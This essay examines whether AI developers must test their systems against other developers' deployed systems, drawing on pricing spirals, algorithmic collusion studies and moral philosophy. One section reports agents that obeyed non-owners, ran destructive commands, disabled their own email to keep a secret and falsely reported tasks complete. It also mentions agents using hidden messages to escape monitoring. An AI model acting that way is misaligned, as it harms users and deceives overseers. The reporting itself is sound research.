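# Developers' duty to test their AI systems against other developers' deployed systems

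## What testing against other developers' systems means

Cross-developer testing means running an AI system together with systems built by other organisations to find out what the combination does. Developers mostly test their systems alone, or with copies of the same system, and then release them into markets, websites and office workflows where they interact with other companies' products. Two products that each behave well alone can produce a bad result together. Businesses are beginning to let AI systems buy, bid and negotiate for them, which has made it a practical question whether developers have a duty to look for such results before release, and how far that duty could reach when no one company controls the combination.

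### Two sellers and a book about flies

The problem is older than today's AI, and one of its clearest examples involves two programs that only multiplied prices. In the spring of 2011 two Amazon booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work in developmental biology by Peter Lawrence. A researcher who wanted a spare copy for the laboratory found the cheaper one on sale for $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011), the head of that laboratory, describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he followed the listing and worked out how the sellers' programs set their prices. Once a day profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. The Register's report, *Amazon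 algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), gives the same multipliers and peak but relies on Eisen for them. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

Each rule makes commercial sense. The owner of profnath presumably had a copy and wanted it to be slightly cheaper than any other new one. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and would have had to buy one from someone else to fill an order. It would therefore have needed to charge well above the competing price and rely on its better customer ratings to attract buyers.

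Together, the rules multiply bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, each full round. Because that number is greater than 1, the price grows without limit. After *n* rounds, it is the starting price times 1.268 to the power *n*. Nobody recorded the actual starting price, but a price of $100 would reach about $18.5 million after 51 rounds and $23.4 million after 52, which is less than eight weeks at one round a day. The price took ten rounds to climb from the laboratory's first sighting to its peak.

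If each seller had tested its program alone, against a rival whose price stayed at $100, the profnath program would have set its price at $99.83 and the bordeebook program at $127.06, and neither would have changed its price again. Both programs would have done what their owners intended, and a tester could have repeated the exercise at any fixed price without seeing anything odd. These tests would have missed the spiral because it depends on the product of the two programs' price multipliers, and each seller had chosen only one of them.

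Either seller could still have prevented the spiral alone by capping its own price. Eisen remarks that neither program had a "sanity check" built in. The fault appeared only when the two programs interacted, but a change to either one would have fixed it. This gives some support to asking a single company to guard against failures of this kind, but the support is limited because a price cap helps only a seller who already suspects that its price could rise out of control.

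### Model, agent, developer, deployer

A *model* is the trained core of an AI system. In most current products it is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools over several steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans the next step, acts through its tools, takes in the outcome, and starts again. Software around the model turns its output into actions and gives it access to files, memory, websites or payment systems. The same model can behave quite differently with other tools or instructions, so a tester who knows which model a rival's agent runs on cannot tell from that alone how the agent will behave.

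A *developer* is the organisation that builds an AI model or system and decides to release it. A *deployer* uses a system in its own business, often one that someone else built. One company can be both. The Amazon sellers profnath and bordeebook were deployers. Eisen does not say who wrote their pricing programs, but several firms were selling such software to retailers at the time. If the sellers had bought their programs from two software firms, those firms would have been the developers, and it is not obvious which of the four parties should have caught the spiral.

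A *counterparty* is a system, built or run by someone else, that the system under test interacts with in use. The *composed system* is all the interacting systems and their shared environment, tested as a whole. In the Amazon case, it was the two programs and the product page that showed each seller's price. An *interaction effect* is an outcome that arises when systems act on one another and that tests of each system alone do not show. Such effects range from misread messages to price-fixing that nobody ordered, and they can occur without the systems exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link between them, including a file that both can edit. Posted prices were enough to link profnath's and bordeebook's programs, which did not need to message each other.

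### Two kinds of testing that are easy to mistake for it

Reid and colleagues argue that a company must test its own agents together, not just one by one, because agents that are safe individually can still fail as a group. But a company's agents are all built on its own assumptions, and other developers' agents are not. The book-pricing rules show how much this can matter. If profnath's owner had run two copies of the undercutting program against each other, the price would have fallen by about a third of one per cent a round, halving in roughly 200 rounds. The test would have predicted a slow fall towards zero, when in fact the price rose once profnath's program met bordeebook's. Two copies of bordeebook's program would have raised the price by 61 per cent a round, and its owner would have found the danger at once. So tests with copies can catch this kind of fault, but whether they do depends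 on which of the two programs the tester owns.

A developer can also examine a competitor's model on its own for faults, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with each other's models in 2025. The tester probes the model directly, for instance to see whether it will deceive a user or help with something dangerous, without involving the tester's own product. This is useful, but it doesn't show how the two developers' systems affect each other. An inspector who examined bordeebook's program this way would have found that it charged 27 per cent more than a rival, which is slightly strange but not a defect. Cross-developer testing requires both systems to run at once, each able to change what the other does next, and it can reveal a serious problem even if it finds nothing wrong with either system.

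### What a developer can see and control

How much of this testing is possible depends on who governs the systems involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Reid and colleagues use the term singular governance for cases where one organisation governs every agent. An insurer, for example, might run a chain of agents that sort, check and assess claims. It sets each agent's goals and permissions and can keep complete logs. It can also run the whole chain, configured as it will be in use, for many rounds in a closed test environment, or deliberately withhold one agent's output and corrupt another's to see whether the rest recover. Reid and colleagues still consider this testing difficult, because the number of possible states grows steeply with each added agent and the same starting point can lead to different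 outcomes. Testers therefore need many repetitions, and the simplified simulations they can afford differ widely from real use. These are difficulties of cost and method, however, not of access to the agents or information about them.

In federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under rules that they negotiated among themselves or that a platform set. Pricing agents that compete on an online marketplace are an example, which would include the two booksellers. Each organisation sees and controls its own agents, and it sees the prices, bids, messages and orders they exchange with others. It cannot inspect the design, configuration or internal state of anyone else's agent, and its logs cover only its own side. Agreed message formats are of limited help, because the sender and receiver can interpret a field labelled "deadline" differently. Some control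 exists above the individual company, since the agreement can require everyone to take part in joint tests, and the platform can provide a place to run them or halt trading when prices move strangely.

Eisen could reconstruct both booksellers' rules from public prices alone in 2011 because each rule was a single multiplier applied repeatedly. An agent built on a language model can respond differently to small changes of wording or to what happened earlier in a negotiation, so a week of watching its prices would not yield a rule accurate to six decimal places.

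In open environments, no authority oversees the participants. An agent on the public internet may meet a counterparty whose owner, purpose and competence are unknown, and may be unable to tell whether it is software or a person. Good conduct in past dealings is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because a hostile counterparty can behave well until it would gain by stopping. The company can still control which tools its own agent can use, how much it can spend, and which strangers it may deal with and on what terms. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every counterparty as untrusted and testing against people acting as attackers. They add that test results become outdated. A booking agent that did well in a marketplace with a handful of others may, six months later, be competing with dozens from many providers for the same scarce slots.

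A system can also move from one setting to another without any decision by its owner. A customer-service agent built for human customers looks like a case of singular governance, but when a customer uses an AI browser to talk to it, the composed system includes an agent the company has never seen. Reid and colleagues' interviews with representatives of a selection of Australian and other firms are a poor basis for a forecast, but they suggest that in mid-2026 organisations seldom connected agents to one another on purpose, and that most public-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict limits. Interactions between agents that customers start are therefore likely to matter sooner than those that companies plan.

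The framework addresses organisations that deploy agents, so applying it to developers takes some care. Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a setting by choosing to operate there. When a developer sells a general-purpose model, its customers make that choice, and the same model may be sorting claims for an insurer, bidding in a marketplace and booking flights on the open web at the same time. The developer knows the model best and can retrain it, while the deployer knows which tools the agent has and whom it will interact with. When a vendor runs the agent for a customer, Reid and colleagues treat the two as jointly deploying one agent. This is a sensible way to draw the boundary of a system, but it gives no rule for dividing the testing between them.

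### The joint evaluation gap

Any duty to test against other developers' systems would face a difficulty that is most acute in the federated setting. Reid and colleagues call it a *joint evaluation gap*, which arises when no single participant can evaluate the composed system. The behaviour that matters involves all the participants' agents, but each participant can see into only its own. A participant also can't build an accurate imitation of a competitor's agent, because that would require information the competitor keeps private.

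Reid and colleagues prefer that participants test together in a shared environment that resembles real use, with the results open to all of them. Where no such environment exists, or where the participants aren't known in advance, a company can build a range of plausible counterparties and test against those, possibly including more copies of its own agent. Reid and colleagues rate this substitute as less valid because the results depend on the tester's assumptions about how other people build their agents. Profnath's hypothetical test with two undercutting copies illustrates the effect a wrong assumption can have.

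Although this gap prevents any one company from evaluating the whole, a company can still learn a great deal about its own part, such as how its agent responds to a counterparty that lies or raises prices every day. The gap does rule out the simplest version of a duty, in which each developer tests its product against everything it will encounter and is responsible for the result, because nobody can perform such a test. A defensible duty would have to ask for something a developer can do, which might include testing against substitutes, taking part in joint tests, or letting competitors test against its own system.

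The duty would also have to specify whom it protects, and protecting only the developer's customers would not be enough. Reid and colleagues point out that when pricing agents settle on high prices without being instructed to, the companies that deploy them typically gain at consumers' expense. A developer that owed this testing only to its customers would therefore have no reason to look for the effect.

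Only the second bookseller to switch on its program could have tested the two programs together before going live, because the first had nothing to test against. AI developers replace their models every few months, so each is regularly in the second bookseller's position, and one company's update can change a composed system even when no other company has changed anything. The question is therefore whether a developer that is about to release or substantially change a model or agent owes it to the people an interaction effect could harm to test it with the deployed systems it is likely to meet, and what the developer owes them instead if it can't get access to those systems.

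## Harms that appear only when systems interact

Developers can't reasonably have a duty to test for harms that nobody could have expected, so the duty could cover only interaction effects that a careful developer can foresee today. The evidence on these effects includes data from real petrol stations for pricing software, but for most other uses it comes from laboratories, where researchers often test copies of one model together instead of different companies' products.

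### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures between agents by whether the agents' goals coincide and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. It leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system, so its list is a natural place to look for interaction effects.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but fail to coordinate their actions. For example, traffic can keep left or right, but a road where drivers do both is dangerous. In a small demonstration, Hammond and colleagues gave extra training to two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. One was trained on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle (move right) and the other on Indian conventions (move left). Another model described road scenes to the pair, and each then chose an action. The specialised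 models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for ordinary copies of GPT-3.5. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting conventions, the result shows that miscoordination can occur, not that it is common. Both models also came from the same developer.

Communication removes much of this problem. If two agents want exactly the same thing, neither has a reason to lie, so one can announce its move and the other can follow. The problem remains when the agents must decide too quickly to exchange messages, or when they don't recognize that there is anything to agree on.

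Hammond and colleagues describe agents whose goals differ but overlap as being in *conflict* whenever they reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Typically, each agent gains by taking a little more, whatever the others do, but all of them lose when everyone does it. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user could choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant would be a nuisance, but if everybody had one, nobody could get a table, even though every assistant was doing what its user wanted. The experimental evidence comes from simulations such as GovSim, in which language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Hammond and colleagues report that even the most advanced of 15 models kept the shared resource from collapsing only 54 per cent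 of the time. However, GovSim tests one model at a time, so it doesn't show how a group of different models would manage.

*Collusion* is cooperation at somebody else's expense, usually the customers' when the agents belong to competing sellers. It does not require an agreement. In what economists call tacit collusion, firms keep prices up without communicating, because each expects the others to respond to a cut. Software agents can also coordinate without communicating because they have a common origin, a possibility Hammond and colleagues mention only in a footnote.

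Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models improve, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. An agent that is better at serving its owner's interests may also be better at getting the last restaurant table or keeping prices high.

Errors and attacks can spread between agents because one agent's output becomes another's input, and this spread can bring on other failures. In a hypothetical example, each hand-off between agents has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a mistake that the next agent doesn't catch. After ten hand-offs, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, even though every agent would pass a test that allowed a 2 per cent error rate.

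An agent that obeys a malicious instruction may also pass it on to other agents. If each affected agent passes it to more than one other on average, the instruction keeps spreading. That average depends on how many agents each one contacts and how readily those agents obey, and a developer can measure only its own agent's contribution. Hammond and colleagues also include the finding that people can misuse models in combination even when testers judged each one safe on its own.

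### Margins at German petrol stations

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines how the software affected the stations' margins. Germany makes stations disclose their prices, so the researchers had detailed price data, but they had no list of the stations that had bought the software and had to infer adoption from behaviour. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, explain the method in an earlier article with the same title (2023). The researchers tracked four aspects of each station's pricing: how often it changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four changed suddenly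 within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect their margins. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often helps pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, and only at stations with local competition.

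In places with just two or three stations, margins rose only if all the stations had adopted the software. An owner who had tried it against a competitor without it, as the first adopter in a small town must have done, would therefore have found no effect on margins. Where all the stations had adopted it, Clark and Ershov put the rise at almost 40 per cent compared with places where none had. (Hammond and colleagues give 28 per cent for two-station markets, but that figure comes from a 2020 working paper.) Drivers saw a much smaller percentage increase, because the margin is only the part of the pump price above the wholesale cost.

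The stations' behaviour suggests why. Once all of them had adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow an increase. A station that undercuts its neighbour gains customers only until the neighbour responds, so it has little reason to cut prices if the response is immediate.

This is strong evidence for an interaction effect, but it doesn't establish that the effect occurs between different developers' systems, because Assad and colleagues could not observe which software each station used. Neighbouring stations may have bought the same product, in which case the vendor could have drawn data from competitors and coordinated them. Clark and Ershov call for a census of the software to separate the possibilities. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by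 any software firm or petrol brand. Research on online shops suggests that algorithms can raise prices even when sellers use different technology. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that some online retailers could change prices more often than others and respond to rivals automatically. In their model based on these facts, simple pricing algorithms raise prices even though the firms are competing in the ordinary way.

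### Pricing agents in the laboratory

Laboratory work on the question expanded rapidly in 2020, when Calvano and colleagues experimented with Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates how much each action earns in each situation and updates the estimates as results come in. Their programs, which all ran the same algorithm, set prices for competing products over many rounds and could not communicate. Given enough time to learn, they kept prices above the competitive level. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer explain in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that the programs' strategies resemble a scheme of rewards and punishments. When one program undercut the other, the other lowered its own price for several rounds, then gradually raised it again.

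Economists disagree about how significant this is. The programs needed long and costly training, and a competitor could easily exploit them. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, adds that some later work attributes the high prices to programs that had not tried enough alternatives, so the apparent collusion may be a failure to explore.

Language models avoid the training problem because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues gave each of two firms an agent built on GPT-4 and ran the market for 300 periods. The agents saw past prices and their own sales, and wrote short notes to read in the next period. Their instructions, in ordinary language, were to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was a machine. Prices soon settled well above the competitive level.

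The wording of the agents' instructions affected the results. One version repeated the goal of long-run profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to high prices, but under the first the two firms earned nearly as much as a single owner of both could have. Agents given that version also wrote more notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with others that advised against a price war. Prices were then substantially higher. A customer who rewrites one sentence of the instructions could therefore get different prices from those the developer found in testing.

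In the main experiments, both firms used the same technology, but Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold when the firms use different pricing agents, and with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found another form of collusion in a game where two firms choose how much of two goods to produce. Each firm withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply, so each was left with one market. These agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, so this study also used only one company's technology.

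Lee's experiment does mix developers, using the cheapest models from four providers (Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek) with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. In each market, four sellers compete for 200 periods. Either all four run the same model, two run one model and two run another, or each runs a different one. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times. Making a unit costs 1.00. The competitive price is 1.33, and a monopolist who owned all four firms would charge 2.05. If everyone charges 2.05, each seller earns about 0.20 a period, but one who cuts to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. Since any seller could earn more for a while by cutting its price, high prices need an explanation.

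To measure collusion, Lee takes the average profit in the last 50 periods and places it on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 the monopoly profit:

(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Markets with four copies of the same model averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's score was negative because its sellers overpriced, not because they competed fiercely. Their average price of 2.62 was well above what a monopolist would charge, and it drove away so many customers that the sellers were worse off too.

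The table below gives the results for the mixed markets. The second column averages the same-model market scores of the models in each mix, which is what a tester who had run only same-model markets might predict.

| Models in the market | Average with copies only | Actual score when mixed | Runs that settled on stable prices, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | 14 |
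| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.40 | 0.02 | 5 |

Lee interprets the gaps between the second and third columns as Gemini pulling a market up and Claude following its rivals down. This may be right, but it needs repeating, because none of the seven comparisons is significant once Lee corrects for the likelihood that some would look significant by luck. That includes the fall in the market with one of each model, which the paper's abstract presents as significant. The mixed markets together scored 0.31, against 0.40 for the same-model ones, and that difference could easily be chance. The safest conclusion is that having different developers' models in a market does not by itself protect customers.

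The results in the last column are harder to dismiss. Four Claude sellers reached stable prices in 19 of 20 runs. When GPT took two of the four places, only 3 runs did, and in another 3 the average price ended below cost, which never happened with Claude alone. Anthropic could not have learned this by testing Claude only against copies of itself. OpenAI would have seen the instability in its first test of GPT against copies, because markets with only GPT sellers never reached stable prices.

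In the mixed markets, DeepSeek's sellers earned the most, followed by Claude's, Gemini's and GPT's. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest starting price, and also ended highest, so sellers who priced a few cents below it took many of its customers. If Gemini's developer had measured only its own agent's profit, it would have seen a slightly disappointing result and could have missed that the agent was keeping prices up for everybody.

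Retaliation can't explain all of these high prices. After the first 30 periods, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and a Claude seller 18 per cent. Mostly the agents stopped changing their prices. This fits the theoretical result in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) that prices can approach the monopoly level even when no strategy contains an explicit threat. An inspector who looked only for threats in a pricing agent might find nothing wrong with it.

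Lee also describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues that paired models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in a two-firm market where firms choose quantities. Pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude didn't reliably reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did. The two experiments had similar results in quite different markets, although both used small, inexpensive models.

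### Agents that bargain

Negotiation differs from pricing because the two agents deal with each other directly, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 real products, from electronics to houses. Five of the models came from OpenAI, two from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model acted as buyer and as seller against all nine, itself included, so 48 of the 81 pairings were between systems from different makers. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another OpenAI model had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, a sensible pair would make no deal. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

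Some models negotiated much better deals than others. As sellers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made 13.3 and 12 times the total profit of the older GPT-3.5. The seller's model affected discounts more than the buyer's did. The average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was selling, but by as much as 14.9 points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was buying. A developer that had tested a shopping agent against one seller model would have learned little about the prices its users would pay when other models were selling.

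Zhu and colleagues also found failures. Some buyers spent more than their budget or paid above the retail price, and some sellers sold below cost. Some pairs kept haggling without reaching an agreement. Buyers with generous budgets settled early, despite instructions to get the lowest price they could.

These failures differ in kind. A buyer that exceeds its limit has broken a plain instruction, and a developer could test for that with a scripted seller instead of a competitor's product. A deadlock results from the combination of two agents. Unequal bargains are harder to classify, because nothing has malfunctioned when a good negotiator beats a poor one, and people have always hired better and worse negotiators. The new concerns are that users may not know their agent is the weaker one, and that it may be weaker in every deal it makes for all its users. The models date from 2025 or earlier,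 so the particular rankings are out of date. The finding that users of weaker models tend to get worse deals is likely to last longer.

### Two weeks with six agents

All these experiments confine the agents to a narrow game. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents have real tools. Its six agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to memory, messaging and a computer. Each agent had a virtual machine and a chat account, most managed their own email, and all could run commands and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

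Shapira and colleagues describe eleven failures. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands on their own machines. Some entered loops that used up computing resources. An attacker could pose as an agent's owner. One agent was under pressure to keep something confidential but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the information was gone. In several cases an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the machine showed otherwise.

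Only a few of these cases involve agents affecting each other. People started most of the agents' actions, and an agent that gives private data to a stranger is faulty whoever the stranger is. In the exceptions, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and agents circulated a libel within their small community. Communication between agents could also help. In five further cases, the attempted attacks failed. In one of these, agents coordinated over suspicious requests, and in another, an attacker broadcast a malicious instruction to the agents, who identified it as a breach of policy.

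The study provides little evidence about how different developers' systems interact, though it used two companies' models. The four agents on one chat server ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the two on the other ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so agents that shared a server always shared a model. Shapira and colleagues were looking for things that can go wrong, and one clear example is enough to show that something can. They don't estimate how often any of these failures would happen.

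### Laboratory curiosities or ordinary faults

A developer could object that nearly all of this happened in simplified settings. Lee's market has four sellers with identical costs, no new competitors, and nobody who might notice that a product has been overpriced for weeks. Companies that lose money on an agent will usually turn it off. None of the research described here has measured a harm from different makers' language-model agents in a real market. Reid and colleagues' interviews also support the objection, as they suggested that few organisations in mid-2026 deliberately connected their agents to other people's.

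Interacting systems have already caused harm in real markets. Customers of the German petrol stations paid higher margins after pricing software arrived. Hammond and colleagues also cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as trading programs reacted to a falling market. Companies have now begun to use language models to set prices. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. The effects of these tools have not been measured, and regulators had no measurements for the petrol stations until several years after the software arrived.

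A better objection is that many supposed interaction effects are ordinary faults that a competent developer would find by testing its product alone. This is true of much of the evidence, including most of *Agents of Chaos* and the budget overruns in the negotiation study. One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the problem would have appeared against a fixed counterparty, such as a script that always offers the same price or sends the same hostile message. If it would, the developer needs better tests but not a competitor's system. By this standard, the instability in the markets that Claude and GPT shared is an interaction effect, and so is the rise in petrol margins, which was absent until every station in the market had adopted algorithmic pricing.

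The objection also applies in part to Lee's high prices. Gemini opened at 3.00 in all 220 of its appearances, so a developer could have discovered this with a single query. But a high opening price is not in itself a harm. When DeepSeek filled the other two places, the market usually stayed near the monopoly price, but the market with one of each model did so in only 3 of 20 runs. Testing Gemini alone would reveal the high opening price that contributes to high market prices, but not which markets would have them.

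### What a careful developer can foresee

Some harms are well evidenced because researchers have found them in a real market or in several independent experiments. One is automated sellers keeping prices above the competitive level. The field data come from petrol sales, and the experiments cover both learning programs and language models, including two experiments that paired different developers' models. Another is runaway feedback between automated prices, as happened with the booksellers and in the Flash Crash. A developer that releases a pricing agent today can't claim to be surprised by either harm. But it can't tell from the literature whether its own agent will raise or lower prices in a particular mix of agents, since even the direction of the effect is uncertain in Lee's results.

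Other harms are plausible, meaning that the mechanism is clear and at least one experiment has produced something like the harm, but nobody knows how common or serious it would be in use. The best evidence is for weaker agents making poor bargains for their users, which Zhu and colleagues observed across three developers' models. Unstable prices in mixed markets have so far appeared in one experiment. The evidence is slightly weaker for the spread of errors, unsafe habits and malicious instructions between agents. This has happened among agents with real tools, but those agents ran on the same model, and the one deliberate broadcast failed. Clashing conventions and the exhaustion of shared resources, such as restaurant tables, are also plausible, but the experiments on them used models from a single maker or one model at a time, and no field data exist on language-model agents.

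The remaining harms are speculative. Reid and colleagues list several that resemble older worries about a single powerful AI, such as agents that coordinate through hidden messages to escape monitoring, or populations of agents that copy themselves, take over shared infrastructure or acquire abilities that no member has alone. Hammond and colleagues report a simulation in which AI agents ran eight nation-states. All five models tested showed some escalation, even from neutral starting conditions, but a war game among language models is very different from a decision by a government. Some of these outcomes would be far worse than inflated petrol prices, and a developer may have good reason to study them for that alone. It would find it much harder to say which counterparties to test against, or what result would count as a failure.

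## Whether developers owe this testing

A developer owes a test of its pricing agent only if it can foresee a harm, it can reduce the danger, and it would be wrong to go ahead without finding out how great the danger is. The last two conditions are open to dispute when half of the danger lies in another company's product.

### From foreseeable harm to a duty to find out

Suppose a drug company is about to sell a sleeping pill. Many of the people who will take it already take another company's painkiller, and the company knows that these two kinds of drug can slow breathing when taken together. It could give both drugs to volunteers under supervision, and if the results were bad it could lower the dose or warn doctors. Few people would accept the company selling the pill without checking, even if each drug is safe alone and somebody else makes the painkiller.

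The argument behind this judgement has four steps:

1. Someone who can foresee that an act may seriously harm other people must take reasonable steps to reduce the risk.
2. Often nobody can tell which steps would be reasonable without knowing whether the danger is real.
3. So someone who can find this out, at a cost in proportion to the possible harm, must do so before acting.
4. Some developers are in this position when they release an agent that will deal with other companies' agents.

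Most of the controversy is about the fourth step. The booksellers' case illustrates the second step, since testing their two programs together would have given them a reason to cap their prices.

A developer that skips such a trial may later say, truthfully, that it did not know, and ignorance is often an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* gives the example of John, who presses a button he takes for a light switch and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. Most philosophers think John's ignorance does not excuse him if he is to blame for it, for instance because he ignored a notice beside the button.

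Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) is the classic treatment of this kind of case. Smith distinguishes the *benighting act*, which culpably leaves a person ignorant, from the wrongful act that the person later does without realising it. John's benighting act is ignoring the notice, and a developer's is skipping the test. Smith describes three positions on whether culpable ignorance excuses the later act: Conservatives hold that it does not, Moderates that it partly does, and Liberals that it fully does. In 1983 she concluded that Conservatives and Moderates could defend themselves only by appealing to moral luck, the idea that a person's blame can depend on results outside their control. She now thinks that even this appeal does not fully support them, and that no argument in their favour is available.

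The dispute has limited importance for a developer because all three positions start from a culpable benighting act and differ over how much blame to add for what happened next. If the Liberals are right, two developers that skip the same test for the same bad reasons are equally to blame, even if only one of their agents goes on to cost anybody money. Anyone judging a developer's testing can therefore do so before any harm occurs.

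Whether skipping the test was culpable in the first place is a harder question. *Culpable Ignorance* (Levy 2016), a reply to the philosopher Philip Robichaud, argues that people are to blame for their ignorance only if they judged that they ought to find out more, had the chance, and failed to take it through weakness of will. Robichaud thinks that culpable ignorance is more common than this. By Levy's standard, a developer that decided it ought to run the test and then dropped it to meet a launch date would be to blame, but one whose staff never thought about other companies' agents might not be.

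Some people who work for developers already accept a duty of realistic testing. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) write that developers must stop relying only on fixed benchmarks and use tests that reflect how people will use agents. They mention trials in closed environments, structured attacks, and long-term studies such as randomised trials. A realistic test of an agent built to negotiate with other companies' agents requires a counterpart for it to negotiate with.

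Gabriel and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They discuss interactions among agents under a separate heading, as a task for developers and policymakers together, and suggest measures including technical standards, incident reporting, and certifying that agents are safe before deployment. All four authors held posts at Google or Google DeepMind, one as a visitor, but they wrote as individuals and did not commit the company to anything.

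### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands", in which so many public officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) examines the same problem in complex organisations. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, reconsiders all four barriers for machine learning.

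The other three barriers are that programmers treat bugs as unavoidable, that people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and that software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. The same habits appear in talk about interacting agents. Calling an outcome "emergent" can suggest that nobody could have prevented it, much as calling a fault a "bug" did in 1996. The word "collusion" makes the agents sound like the culprits, even though companies built and deployed them.

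Cooper and colleagues explain that someone is to blame for a harm only if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. Interaction effects make both hard to establish. In the booksellers' spiral, each program raised its price only in response to the other, and it is hard to call either faulty, so an investigator might reasonably find no one to blame.

A contributor may also say that its own act made no difference. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shooter left him worse off than he would have been anyway. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. He applied the same idea to harms in which each person's contribution is too small to notice.

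Parfit's answer isn't needed for many interaction effects. Either bookseller could have stopped the spiral, and in the smallest petrol markets each station's choice mattered. But if thousands of restaurant assistants reserve tables that their users won't need, withdrawing one developer's assistant might make no noticeable difference to any diner. *Taxing Meat*, a paper on antibiotic resistance, argues that fairness requires each contributor to do its share of the work of prevention, however small its own effect. The maker of a restaurant assistant might do its share by testing the assistant in a simulated town full of other assistants and limiting how many tables it can hold.

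### Duty without blame

A duty can exist before an event even if nobody can assign blame afterwards. In *The Tripartite Model*, Collins (2019) distinguishes causal responsibility from two kinds of moral responsibility. The first concerns who deserves blame, based on a judgement about the past. The second, which she calls "duty", concerns what someone must now do, and should be taken into account when deciding how to act. She warns against treating these two kinds as aspects of the same thing.

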